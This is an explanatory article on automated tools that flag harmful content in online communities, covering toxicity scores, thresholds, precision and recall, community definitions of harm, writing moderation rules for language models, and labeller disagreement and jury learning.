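# Automated Tools That Flag Harmful Content in Online Communities, and Whether Members Experience Less Harm

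## What flagging tools do and how they could change members' experience

A flagging tool is software that marks posts or comments as possibly harmful. Flagged items either go to a moderator, a person who enforces the community's rules, or trigger an automatic action such as hiding the item. Forums, Facebook groups, Discord servers and large social platforms all use these tools, mainly because members post far more than any team of people can read. The simplest tools search for words on a banned list. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort harmful text from harmless. The newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can take a community's written rules as instructions.

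Communities usually install flagging tools to protect members. But a tool may flag exactly what its builders intended and still leave members no better off, either because the builders chose the wrong content to target or because the flagged comments had already reached everyone they were going to hurt.

Automated moderation is older than the current AI systems. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, traces it from spam filters and keyword lists through hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. In 2020 the pandemic left platforms with fewer human moderators just as social media use surged, and they handed much of the work to software. EFF argued at the time that the change should be temporary. York and McSherry now call automated moderation a permanent feature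 of how platforms govern speech.

It is hard to determine how much moderation is automated in 2026. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record of each moderation action, and the eight biggest social platforms filed about 630 million for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok processed 91% of its records by fully automated means, while X marked nearly all of its records as non-automated despite acting almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram marked no records as fully automated, yet described extensive automation in their summary reports. These records are too inconsistent to support an industry-wide percentage. Still, automation is clearly routine on the biggest platforms, and it is growing at Meta, where AI does half of content review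 by the company's own figure (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

Volunteer-run communities also rely on automation. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities and attributed 44% of the 4.3 million actions to bots. Those logs stop in November 2022 and come mostly from political and controversial communities that chose to publish them, so the share elsewhere on Reddit today could be quite different.

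### The path of one comment

Suppose a new parent asks a parenting forum why their baby won't sleep, and another member replies, "People like you shouldn't have children." The forum and the numbers that follow are invented.

A reply normally appears on the page as soon as its author posts it. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* that human moderators mostly work reactively, looking at content after somebody has complained. Until then everyone can read it, and if nobody complains, it may stay up for good.

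The flagging tool gives the reply a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The reply contains no swearing or slurs, so it gets a middling 0.62. Such a score is a guess about readers in general, based only on the words, and can be badly wrong. The Perspective API, a scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, once rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic. Some tools, such as Reddit's AutoModerator, don't produce a score. AutoModerator checks whether a comment matches patterns that the community's own moderators have written.

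Next the tool compares the score with a threshold and flags the text if the score is at or above it. The tool flags the reply if the threshold is 0.6 but leaves it in place if the threshold is 0.7, even though the reply hurts the parent just as much in both cases.

The tool's settings also determine what happens to a flagged reply. The tool can leave the reply visible and queue it for a moderator, hide it until a moderator has reviewed it, or remove it outright. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), the European records have one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether software decided what to do about it. On Reddit, the queue collects complaints from members, AutoModerator matches and items from the company's own spam detection, according to Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*. A moderator can then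 approve the item, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread so that nobody can reply.

Moderators may reverse a tool's decision or each other's. Alipour and colleagues describe a comment that AutoModerator removed because of a word filter. One moderator restored it, and another removed it again.

The last step, and the one members notice, is who reads the reply. If 100 people would eventually have read it and a moderator removes it after 40 have, the removal prevents 60 views. The parent who asked the question is very likely among the 40. If the tool had held the reply back immediately, almost nobody would have seen it, but the tool would also have immediately hidden every harmless comment it wrongly flagged.

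Wrongly flagging a post can harm the member who wrote it. Gilbert (2026) moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert writes that the team has sometimes banned real people it mistook for bots, and describes seeing people withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly flagged their writing as AI-generated. Humans made these errors, but software can make them faster and more often.

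### Who sets the rules

Facebook and TikTok each write one set of standards for all their users and enforce it with large-scale automated flagging and contracted professionals. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan contrast this with the community-reliant model of Reddit and Discord, where volunteer members write local rules, configure the tools and remove content that breaks the rules.

Volunteer moderators must uphold Reddit's sitewide policy and make an effort to remove and report content that violates it, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing to the state of California. Reddit can restrict or ban a community that keeps breaking that policy. A comment therefore has to satisfy two sets of rules, and the local set is often stricter. AskHistorians removes jokes, bare links and short answers, which most other places would welcome. Local rules can also be looser.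 Park and colleagues used norms shared by the great majority of Reddit's largest communities, such as those against personal attacks and vulgar slurs, and noted that some communities openly allow what those norms forbid.

Both kinds of moderation can exist on one platform. Facebook enforces its own standards everywhere, while volunteers run the groups inside it. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a study of one such group in Bangladeshi higher education, recounts earlier research in which Facebook group moderators cared more about keeping control of the final decision than about a tool's accuracy. That makes sense because a ready-made tool usually applies rules from outside the community, and a moderator who can overrule it can apply the community's own definition of harm instead.

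Newer tools are designed to take a community's own rules into account from the start. Reddit's Rules Hub uses a large language model to interpret the intention behind those rules, whereas AutoModerator was limited to keywords. Reddit still supplies the model that interprets each community's rules. Loupia (2026), in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*, reports that Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months in more than 700 communities, then opened it to all newly created ones in August.

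### Terms

Some of these words have looser meanings elsewhere. "Flag" in particular often means a complaint from a member, which here is a report.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging tool | Software that marks posts or comments as possibly harmful, for a moderator to review or for automatic action | Reddit's AutoModerator |
| Flag | The mark itself; a complaint made by a member is a report | AutoModerator matches a banned word and puts the comment in the queue |
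| Moderator | A person who enforces a community's rules, either a volunteer member or a paid reviewer | A historian who volunteers at AskHistorians |
| Experienced harm | Hurt that members themselves say they suffered, whether or not the content broke a rule | The parent tells a survey that the reply was humiliating |
| Community definition of harm | An account of what counts as harmful in one particular community, which may differ from the platform's rules | The parenting forum counts any attack on someone's fitness as a parent |
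| Toxicity score | A number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable | 0.62 for the reply to the parent |
| Threshold | The score at or above which a tool flags a text | A threshold of 0.6 catches that reply; 0.7 lets it through |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | The tool flags 100 comments and 80 are harmful: 0.8 |
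| Recall | The share of harmful items that the tool flags | The forum had 200 harmful comments and the tool flagged 80 of them: 0.4 |
| Wrongful flag | A flag on content that is not harmful by the community's own definition (a false positive) | A member quotes an insult in order to ask for advice about it, and the tool flags the question |
| Exposure | How often members see harmful content | A member comes across three attacks on parents in a week |
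| Prevalence | The share of all content views that fall on content judged to break the rules | One view in 1,000 falls on hate speech |
| Hiding and removal | Hiding keeps content out of view, usually without telling its author; removal deletes it, usually with a notice | Hidden: the author still sees the reply and nobody else does. Removed: the reply is gone and the author gets a message |
| Standard deviation (SD) | A unit for the size of an effect, relative to how much people differ from one another on the measure | Distress ratings have an SD of 10 points, so a fall of 2 points is 0.2 SD |

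In practice, a tool can have high precision but much lower recall. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. The software was nearly always right when it acted, but it missed almost half of what it should have caught. Facebook also reported an accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, of 1.00. Accuracy can be that high despite the misses because nearly everything people post is harmless, and a tool that leaves harmless posts alone is correct nearly all the time. YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme, with an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015. Anyone who chooses a tool for its accuracy could therefore get one that misses nearly all harmful content.

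"Right" in these figures also means right by the company's rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* define precision as the percentage of removals that were correct, and these removals are for violations of Meta's policies. A group that defines harm differently would get different figures from the same software on the same posts.

Measures of prevalence and exposure also need careful reading. The table's prevalence of one view in 1,000 is roughly what Facebook first disclosed for hate speech. Park and colleagues counted comments instead of views, and estimated that 4.44% of comments that had not been removed from Reddit's most popular communities in December 2020 broke a widely shared norm, or about one in 23. The two figures can't show which site was worse because they count different things and define violations differently.

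### From a flag to less harm

The case for flagging tools runs through five assumptions, and all of them have to hold.

1. The definition that the tool applies matches what hurts members. This fails if the tool looks for swearing while members suffer mostly from politely worded contempt.
2. The detector finds the content that fits the definition. This fails if the hurt depends on something outside the text, such as a history between two members.
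3. The action lowers exposure. This fails if moderators get to a comment after most of its readers have, or if the author simply posts it again in other words.
4. Lower exposure means less hurt. This fails if a few severe incidents do most of the damage and those are the ones that get through.
5. The tool does little harm of its own. This fails if wrongful flags silence the people it was meant to protect, for instance members who describe abuse they have received.

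Modest losses at each stage combine into a large one, because the fractions that remain are multiplied together. Suppose a forum's definition of harmful content covers 70% of the comments that hurt members, the tool flags half of those, and the action prevents 60% of the views that each flagged comment would have had. If hurtful comments all attract about the same number of readers, exposure falls by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, or 21%, and 79% of the hurtful views remain. Even if the tool flagged every comment the definition covers, exposure would fall by only 42%. A forum that can't improve its tool might still reduce exposure by rewriting its definition or by acting sooner.

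The multiplication gives only the reduction in exposure, which is 21% fewer views of hurtful content. Estimating how much less hurt members feel requires measuring the members themselves. Park and colleagues, who sampled and labelled comments, acknowledge that surveys better capture how seeing a violation affects someone. Any distress that wrongful flags cause must then be subtracted from the reduction in hurt.

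## Finding out what a community's members experience as harm

A flagging tool can protect members only from what its definition of harm covers, so a community needs to know what hurts its members before it picks software. Reading through old posts and marking the nasty ones misses a lot, because the same words can hurt or not depending on who wrote them, who read them and what had happened before.

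In a Reddit community about gender and identity, someone answered a post about queer experiences with a long personal story that included the phrase "I'm a real woman." A trans woman might write that about herself, but someone else might write it to mock trans women. The moderator looked up the author's history, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and its author. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe this case from a study of 13 online communities by Google's Jigsaw and the consultancy ReD Associates. They also describe a moderator who quietly removed "snitches get stitches" from a heated thread. The moderator didn't think the author meant violence, but had seen the phrase start fights.

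The harm a post does also depends on the reader's state of mind. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of about 5,300 people, nearly all with a history of self-harm. Just over half said the effect of seeing or sharing such content depended on their emotions at the time. Another 35% said it worsened their mood, and only 1.5% said it improved it. So the content matters, but the post alone doesn't show which readers it will hurt.

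Some striking figures on this gap come from Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on keeping users safe from 2009 to 2015. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee what the company's reporting tools had shown by the end of that period:

- Well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no company policy.
- In half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders.
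- When someone reported a post, its author said 90% of the time that they hadn't meant to upset anyone.

Taken at face value, this means a tool that enforced Facebook's policies perfectly would have dealt with fewer than one in ten of the problems people reported. A broader definition wouldn't have fixed this if it still relied on how content looks to an outsider, who may not see that a party photo could hurt the one classmate who wasn't invited.

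But this is one insider's testimony. It gives no sample sizes and doesn't explain how staff decided that something looked benign. Bejar was also campaigning for regulation by then, and people who have upset someone have an obvious reason to say they didn't mean to. Many reports may also have been trivial, which would inflate the 90% figure for issues that broke no policy. That objection applies less to the finding about teenagers, who had themselves singled out those experiences as intense.

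### What makes one harm worse than another

Members asked about harm will describe many kinds of experience, and a community needs a way to sort them. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) bases its framework on interviews conducted over ten months with 40 experts, mostly in content moderation and policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. The researchers, who were more interested in participants' reasons than in their rankings, asked each person to rank 20 categories of content, such as hate speech, animal abuse and spam, and explain the order.

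They sorted the harms that participants described into four types. Physical harm is bodily injury, including self-injury, sexual abuse and death. Emotional harm ranges from annoyance to lasting trauma. Relational harm is damage to someone's reputation or to their personal, professional or community relationships. Financial harm is material loss, including the loss of digital property such as an account. One incident can cause several types of harm. For example, if someone posts a person's sexual images without consent, the victim may suffer distress, stigma at work and lost income.

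The framework then lists eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere. The paper also discusses a ninth dimension, medium, because 27 participants thought images and video were worse than text.

Participants didn't always agree on how a dimension should count. Of the 31 who brought up intent, 18 thought an innocent intention could outweigh the impact, mainly in mild cases such as parents posting bath-time photos of their children. The other 13 put impact first, particularly for serious outcomes such as physical harm. Participants reached no consensus on whether harm is worse in public or in private. One expert said that victims of sexual blackmail in private messages often don't know whom to turn to. Another said that public harassment had driven people out of online public spaces altogether.

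Personal experience also changed the rankings. One expert put hard drug sales near the bottom, reasoning that buyers know what they are doing. A woman who belonged to several groups for mothers of addicts ranked the same category as highly severe. Legality had little influence on the rankings, even for participants with legal expertise.

The framework is a good source of questions, but a community can't use it to determine which harms are worst. Participants judged short descriptions of content categories, never real posts, and the researchers didn't measure how much worse one category was than another. Facebook partly funded the work. The ratings also depended on who was asked. Ordinary users generally rated the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than the industry experts did. Scheuerman and colleagues note that both groups' views differ greatly from those of people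 who live with these conditions, and suggest that some groups may be poorly suited to judging some harms.

Broad types of harm can also hide what is specific to a group. *Beyond Harassment* (2026), a study of disabled people in social virtual reality, criticises existing taxonomies for using labels such as "psychological harm" without connecting the harm to disability. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) argues that harm taxonomies mix up content (an insult), intention (a scam) and effect (emotional harm). A community can avoid this by recording separately what someone posted, what they seem to have meant and how it affected the person who read it.

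### Differences between countries

Two of the same researchers led a larger survey on severity, *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021). It covered 1,696 adult Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Respondents imagined seeing a particular post, such as one that called people from a certain country insects, then named a fine for its author and an amount that Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. The amounts had no upper limit, so respondents could rate one harm as a thousand times worse than another, which a five-point scale doesn't allow. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to a common range and averaged the two amounts.

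In every country, severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst. If each step up a ranking made content 10% more severe, for example, content 20 places higher would be almost seven times as severe (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7). A community that only counts harmful posts would therefore badly underestimate the few worst ones.

However, people in different countries differed significantly in which content they considered more severe. That is a reason to doubt any single worldwide ranking, but the survey can't provide a ranking for a particular forum either. Each person rated a random half of the 66 types of content, so each type got only about 100 ratings per country, all for imagined posts on Facebook. Two communities in the same country could also differ greatly, as forums about drugs show.

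### One piece of drug advice in two forums

On TalkingSober, a forum for people in recovery, a member described a way of taking a drug that would do less damage to the nose, in case somebody relapsed. Another member objected that talk of "what ifs" gives an addicted mind excuses, and said people should offer advice on preventing a relapse instead. The first member accepted this and promised not to do it again. In the same thread, *Curious about the harm reduction rules on TalkingSober*, someone who had worked in harm reduction for almost six years agreed that the topic needed care on the forum, if it belonged there at all.

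Harm reduction is a public health approach to making drug use less dangerous, whether or not the person stops. It is the central purpose of Reddit communities such as r/Drugs, where the same comment would be ordinary help. The table applies the framework to that comment in both places. Its entries illustrate how members might reason and are not survey results.

| Dimension | Forum for people who use drugs | Sobriety forum |
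|---|---|---|
| Perspectives: who is the target, and who merely sees it? | No target; readers may avoid an injury | No target; a reader with cravings may suffer |
| Intent: what did the author mean to do? | Prevent injury | Prevent injury |
| Agency: did the reader have a choice? | Came looking for this kind of advice | Came to get away from drug use |
| Experience: what has the person judging it lived through? | Perhaps an injury that good advice would have prevented | Perhaps a relapse that began with a "what if" |
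| Scale: how many people does it affect? | Everyone who follows the advice, for better or worse | Every reader whom it tempts |
| Urgency: how quickly must someone act? | Quickly if the advice is wrong | Quickly if a reader is close to relapse |
| Vulnerability: how easily could the reader come to harm? | Most easily if new to the drug | Most easily if newly sober |
| Sphere: is it public or private? | Public, so others can correct mistakes | Public, so people who never asked will see it |
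| Medium: is it text, image or video? | Text | Text |

The comment's wording and its author's intent are the same in both columns. Agency and vulnerability differ most, and a tool can't detect either from the comment.

Frank talk can also be unsafe in a drug forum. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, interviewed experienced moderators of such communities on Reddit, including r/Drugs, which had over a million subscribers in September 2024. These moderators need pharmacological knowledge to judge whether members' advice is safe, since a wrong dose can injure someone. They also deal with emergencies and watch the drug market outside the platform for new dangers. A simple rule for or against drug talk would fail their members, and the researchers argue for tools that lay out the competing considerations instead of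 sorting posts into two categories.

The moderators also have to work around the platform's rules. Companies prohibit promoting illegal activity partly to limit their own legal liability, but those rules can also cover advice on preventing overdoses or spotting contaminated drugs. Automated systems may wrongly classify that advice as promotion and remove it. A ban for repeated violations would cut members off from their whole support network. The study's main limitation is that it relies on moderators, who know their communities well but may never hear about some of the things that harm members.

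Software that treats any mention of drugs as a danger sign would flag a lot of content that helps people. *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (2025) maps drug-related hashtags on TikTok and classes 34% of the content as recovery advocacy, 28% as humour that helps people cope, 13% as education and 6.5% as depictions of active drug use. These figures cover what TikTok's algorithm surfaced, so depictions of drug use could make up a larger share of what people upload.

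### Polite questions on AskHistorians

On drug forums, alarming words can protect people. The history forum AskHistorians had the opposite problem in 2020, when harmless-looking questions conveyed racism. For *Towards Intersectional Moderation*, Gilbert (2023) studied the forum after joining its moderation team as a researcher in January 2020.

After police murdered George Floyd in May 2020, users began asking questions inspired by the protests, such as how looters were dealt with during the Los Angeles riots, about terrorism, and whether resistance movements had worked in largely white Western countries. Few asked about the history of racism in the United States. The moderators also noticed more questions from people who wanted to promote racism while keeping plausible deniability, a tactic known as "Just Asking Questions."

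Any one of these questions could come from a curious student. The moderators recognised the tactic from the timing, the framing and the number of similar questions. A toxicity score for a single post doesn't measure any of these. An angry reply that calls the question racist may well score higher than the question itself. Gilbert cites earlier research on "civility" algorithms that removed posts calling out racism and left the racist posts up.

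This account comes from the moderators, and some of the people they suspected may have been sincere. The moderators discussed this possibility when racist talking points appeared under a post they had written on the history of police violence. One of them thought some commenters were just people who didn't think critically, rather than white nationalists, and asked whether a ban was too harsh. The team decided to ban them anyway. A community that includes disguised hostility in its definition will have to accept that it will misjudge some sincere people.

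### Asking the members

Interviews are the best place to start, because a community can't write a useful form or ballot until it knows what members would put on it. Abonizio and colleagues spent two to four hours with each participant, asked moderators to walk them through one real decision at a time, and compared the written rules with what people did.

All 13 communities relaxed their rules in some places or at some times. A Discord server about UFOs, for example, banned personal attacks and spam, yet it had a channel for resolving conflicts where members insulted each other for hours. Moderators allowed that but still removed racist slurs and bullying. Copying the server's written rules into a flagging tool would have shut down a channel that members valued.

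An interviewer can do the same with harm by asking for a specific incident, then what led up to it, who was involved and what the member did afterwards. *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying*, a study of 1,964 adolescents in Italy, Germany, Estonia and Turkey, examined five criteria that make good follow-up questions: whether the act was intentional, repeated, anonymous or public, and whether there was an imbalance of power. It also helps not to define harm in advance. Revealing Reality's *How people are harmed online testing a model from a user perspective* (2022) drew on people who said they had suffered significant harm or come across illegal content, and allowed their definitions to differ from those of the law or the regulator.

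Interviews take a lot of time, reach few people, and often miss the people a community most needs to hear from. Abonizio and colleagues interviewed 26 moderators and only 13 other members, and found that the two groups sometimes understood a community's purpose and norms differently. Members who left because of harassment are the hardest to reach, so a community should try to contact former members too.

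Report forms reach many more people, and reach them just after something has happened. Facebook's form under Bejar asked teenagers what was going on, what emotion they felt and how intense it was, in language that staff had developed with teenagers. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed the questions for bullying and harassment. By the end 82% did, even though the form had become longer. The later version also covered more kinds of problems and offered more specific help, so the increase can't be attributed to the wording alone.

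Bejar now recommends reporting options such as "it's gross" or "it makes me feel bad about myself," because people who find no option that fits may have to misdescribe their experience to report it. A small forum could add one optional box where members describe what happened and how it affected them, then read the answers every month and group them by hand.

Report forms miss everyone who stays silent, and that may be nearly everyone. Only about 1% of the people who described a bad experience in a later Instagram survey had reported the content. Reports can also be malicious, so treating each one as evidence of harm would have led AskHistorians to conclude that its post about racism and police violence was hurting members. The post still had 136 reports after Reddit deleted the worst. Of these, 52 alleged misinformation, 51 complained of soapboxing, and most of the 15 that users wrote in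 their own words contained racist, ableist or homophobic language.

Workshops let people react to each other's examples, which is useful once interviews and reports have produced some hard cases. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) held four workshops where a total of 18 people designed an imaginary phone keyboard that would respond to toxic messages as someone typed. Participants said that whether a message is toxic depends on the platform's culture, the relationship between sender and recipient, and histories of oppression.

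The researchers ran separate workshops for design researchers, experts on online abuse, moderators and people who regretted toxic messages they had sent. A community could do the same, because separate sessions make it easier to speak freely. But none of the four groups was recruited for having received abuse, and a community that wants to learn what its members experience as harm should start by inviting people who have. Workshops are also small, and a few confident speakers can dominate them.

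A vote can then show whether the wider membership accepts the resulting definition. It shouldn't be the only method, because it doesn't measure how badly each person is hurt. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 members belong to a minority that is the target of running jokes. If 45 of them want the jokes gone, and so do 95 of the other 950 members, the proposal fails with 14% of the vote, even though 90% of the people targeted support it. Asking voters how strongly the issue affects them, and counting the affected group separately, would reveal this. Some members won't want to disclose that they belong to such a group, so the ballot has to be anonymous.

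### When the majority is prejudiced

The running joke points to a serious objection to local definitions. If most members share a prejudice, asking the community what counts as harm will build that prejudice into the tool. AskHistorians began with a hands-off approach, and as it grew, its members saw users upvote Holocaust denial and other hateful myths. Gilbert argues that voting can silence marginalised people in this way. Moderators have blind spots too. None of the AskHistorians moderators in 2020 was Black, and few had expertise in anti-Black racism. But majorities don't always vote for prejudice. The moderators' post on police violence drew considerable pushback but far more support, and with 38,234 upvotes it became the forum's most upvoted post.

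One reply is that the platform's own rules can set a minimum standard for every community. Abonizio and colleagues call these rules a first layer of defence. If the platform bans racist abuse, a forum whose members enjoy racist jokes would still have to remove the jokes, and AskHistorians could also remove disguised racism.

This works only if the platform sets a high enough minimum standard and enforces it. Reddit had long resisted banning racism. In June 2020, AskHistorians restricted posting in protest, and 90 other communities that wrote in solidarity shut down. Days later, Reddit's chief executive announced plans to address hate explicitly in the content policy.

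A platform-wide minimum can also forbid too much. In the drug forums, the platform's rules threatened useful advice, while the local moderators understood why members needed it. The reply to the objection is therefore much stronger for rules against attacking people, such as bans on threats and racist abuse, than for rules against whole subjects, because banning a subject across the platform can remove information that keeps members safe.

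## Turning the definition into labels and written rules

Once a community has defined what harms its members, it has to put that definition into a form that software can apply. It can train a classifier on comments that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, or write the definition as a rule for a large language model to read with each new comment.

A trained classifier is cheap and fast to run, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* points out that collecting enough examples takes time and money, and that every policy change requires retraining. These drawbacks are real, though OpenAI had a reason to stress them because it was introducing its own model for applying written rules. With such a model, a moderator can make a new exception by adding a sentence to the rule, without retraining.

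A language model can also work from examples if its instructions include past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of instructions on posts from the social network Bluesky. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On 1,000 random posts, the best model scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with past decisions. The researchers judged only 27 of those posts unsafe, so a few different answers would have changed either score. However, the commercial models took about three times as long and cost about three times as much when they used past decisions.

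When the models got only short definitions of each type of harm, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the written policy roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

### From "no personal attacks" to a usable rule

According to OpenAI, even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filters that catch too much. A rule like "No personal attacks" could easily cause all three problems. On the parenting forum from the first section, it leaves unclear whether "that's terrible advice" is an attack, whether a member may insult a politician or their own mother-in-law, and whether someone may quote an abusive message to ask how to answer it. Two moderators could give opposite answers and both believe they were enforcing the rule.

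*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a guide to writing rules for OpenAI's model, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and short borderline examples. A moderator could rewrite the forum's rule like this:

1. Instruction: "Decide whether this comment attacks another member. Answer 'attack', 'allowed' or 'ask a moderator', and quote the line of this rule that decided it."
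2. Definitions: "A member is anyone who posts here. An attack is a statement or question that treats a member as stupid, bad or unfit to be a parent."
3. Criteria: "A comment can be an attack even if it is polite, or aimed at a group that the member belongs to. Members may criticise advice and decisions, insult themselves, and quote an attack in order to report it or ask for help. The exception for quotations doesn't cover anything the author adds."
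4. Examples: the comments in the table below, with their answers.

| Comment | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "People like you shouldn't have children." | Attack | Treats a member as unfit to be a parent |
| "That's dangerous. Never give a newborn water." | Allowed | Criticises advice |
| "My sister called me an unfit mother. What do I say to her?" | Allowed | Quotes an attack to ask for help |
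| "I'm such an idiot, I forgot the nappies again." | Allowed | The author insults only themselves |
| "Do you even like your kids?" | Attack | A question that treats a member as a bad parent |
| "Wow, mother of the year." | Ask a moderator | Could be praise or sarcasm, depending on the thread |

The definition doesn't cover politicians or mothers-in-law, because they aren't members. If the forum wants to protect them too, it needs another rule. The written rule should avoid words such as "generally" and "excessive", because they leave the limit unclear. Examples should be close to that limit, since an obvious death threat would do very little to help the model apply this rule.

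Asking the model to quote the line that decided its answer helps moderators find conflicts within the rule. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of Bluesky's policy. On some posts, one model relied on the definition of "rude" while the other relied on an exception. The forum's rule could cause the same problem when someone quotes an insult and then adds one of their own, so the last sentence of the criteria defines the exception's limits. But adding more text isn't always better. In decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two models never cited 40% of the policy's 177 rules.

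Before giving the rule to any software, the forum should test it with people. Two moderators who didn't write it can each apply it to the same 30 or so real comments. Wherever they disagree, the rule probably needs another sentence or example.

### Choosing the labellers

A forum that wants to train a classifier can give the same rule to its labellers. It first gathers comments, including many borderline ones because a random sample contains few harmful ones. Several people label each comment without seeing each other's answers. The forum then decides how to handle disagreements, trains the classifier on most of the comments and keeps the rest for testing. It has to choose its labellers carefully because their judgement becomes the tool's definition of harm.

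*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) examined how much labellers' identities affect their ratings. It used 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform, two-thirds of which were chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Each comment got five ratings from each of three groups of US labellers: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. Labellers used a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic."

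On average, the groups barely differed. Control labellers' odds of rating a comment as more toxic were about 4% lower than LGBTQ labellers' and not statistically significantly different from African American labellers'. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control group's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ group's and 29% lower than the African American group's.

The groups disagreed in both directions, which these averages don't show. The control group's average rating differed from the African American group's by at least one point on about 12% of comments, and from the LGBTQ group's on almost the same share. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups agreed exactly. The control group called more of the disputed comments toxic than either of the other groups did. Outsiders may therefore miss some attacks on a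 group and mistake some harmless talk about it for abuse.

With only five ratings per group, chance alone would produce some of these gaps. But the labellers had to score at least 75% on a screening test, which may have excluded people with unusual views and made the groups look more alike.

Identity is also only a rough guide to how someone will label. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two labeller characteristics were associated with toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data, and both were attitudes to the item: whether labellers were fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. This is close to circular, since anyone who wants a post removed will probably call it toxic, but it's still a good reason not to recruit two people from a group and treat their labels as the group's opinion. The parenting forum would do better to look for members who have been attacked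 as parents, whatever their background.

### What a majority vote erases

In an invented example, a father raising a baby with his husband asks the forum about night feeds, and someone replies, "Poor kid. Every baby needs a mother." Ten members, three of whom are raising children in same-sex couples, label the reply under the new rule.

| Labeller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
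| In a same-sex couple? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is it an attack? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only four of the ten labellers call the reply an attack, so the majority label is "allowed." All three of the parents it targets call it an attack, but only one of the other seven does. If the forum keeps only the majority label, it loses any record of this difference, and a classifier learns that such replies are harmless. Hiring more labellers in the same proportions wouldn't help, because a vote of 40 to 60 gives the same result as 4 to 6.

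Majority voting is a common way to settle disagreements over labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that used it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It proposes adding each group's extra rules to a model of the majority's judgement. That could catch the reply about mothers, but because the extra rules can only make the model flag more, they can't fix cases where the majority objects to an item that the group mentioned in it finds harmless.

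Jury learning can change decisions in either direction. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built software that learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. A moderator then chooses the make-up of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software picks labellers who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other matching labellers and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

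If the forum gave six seats to parents in same-sex couples, and jurors voted in the same proportions as in the table, about 6.9 of the 12 (6 + 6 × 1/7) would call the reply an attack. That is 57%, enough to reverse the decision. The forum could also assign seats by topic, giving adoptive parents half of them when a comment was about adoption.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original labelling pool, and these juries changed 14% of the software's decisions. Jury learning also predicted individuals' ratings more accurately than an ordinary classifier. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65 for Black labellers and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian labellers. The experiment shows that the choice of jurors affects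 the decisions, but not that a community's members would prefer the new ones. Someone still has to decide the jury's makeup, though other members can see that choice and object to it.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. When they split between "hate speech" and "offensive," they had often highlighted much the same words as their reason, so the main cause was probably different views of where offensive language becomes hate speech, rather than careless reading.

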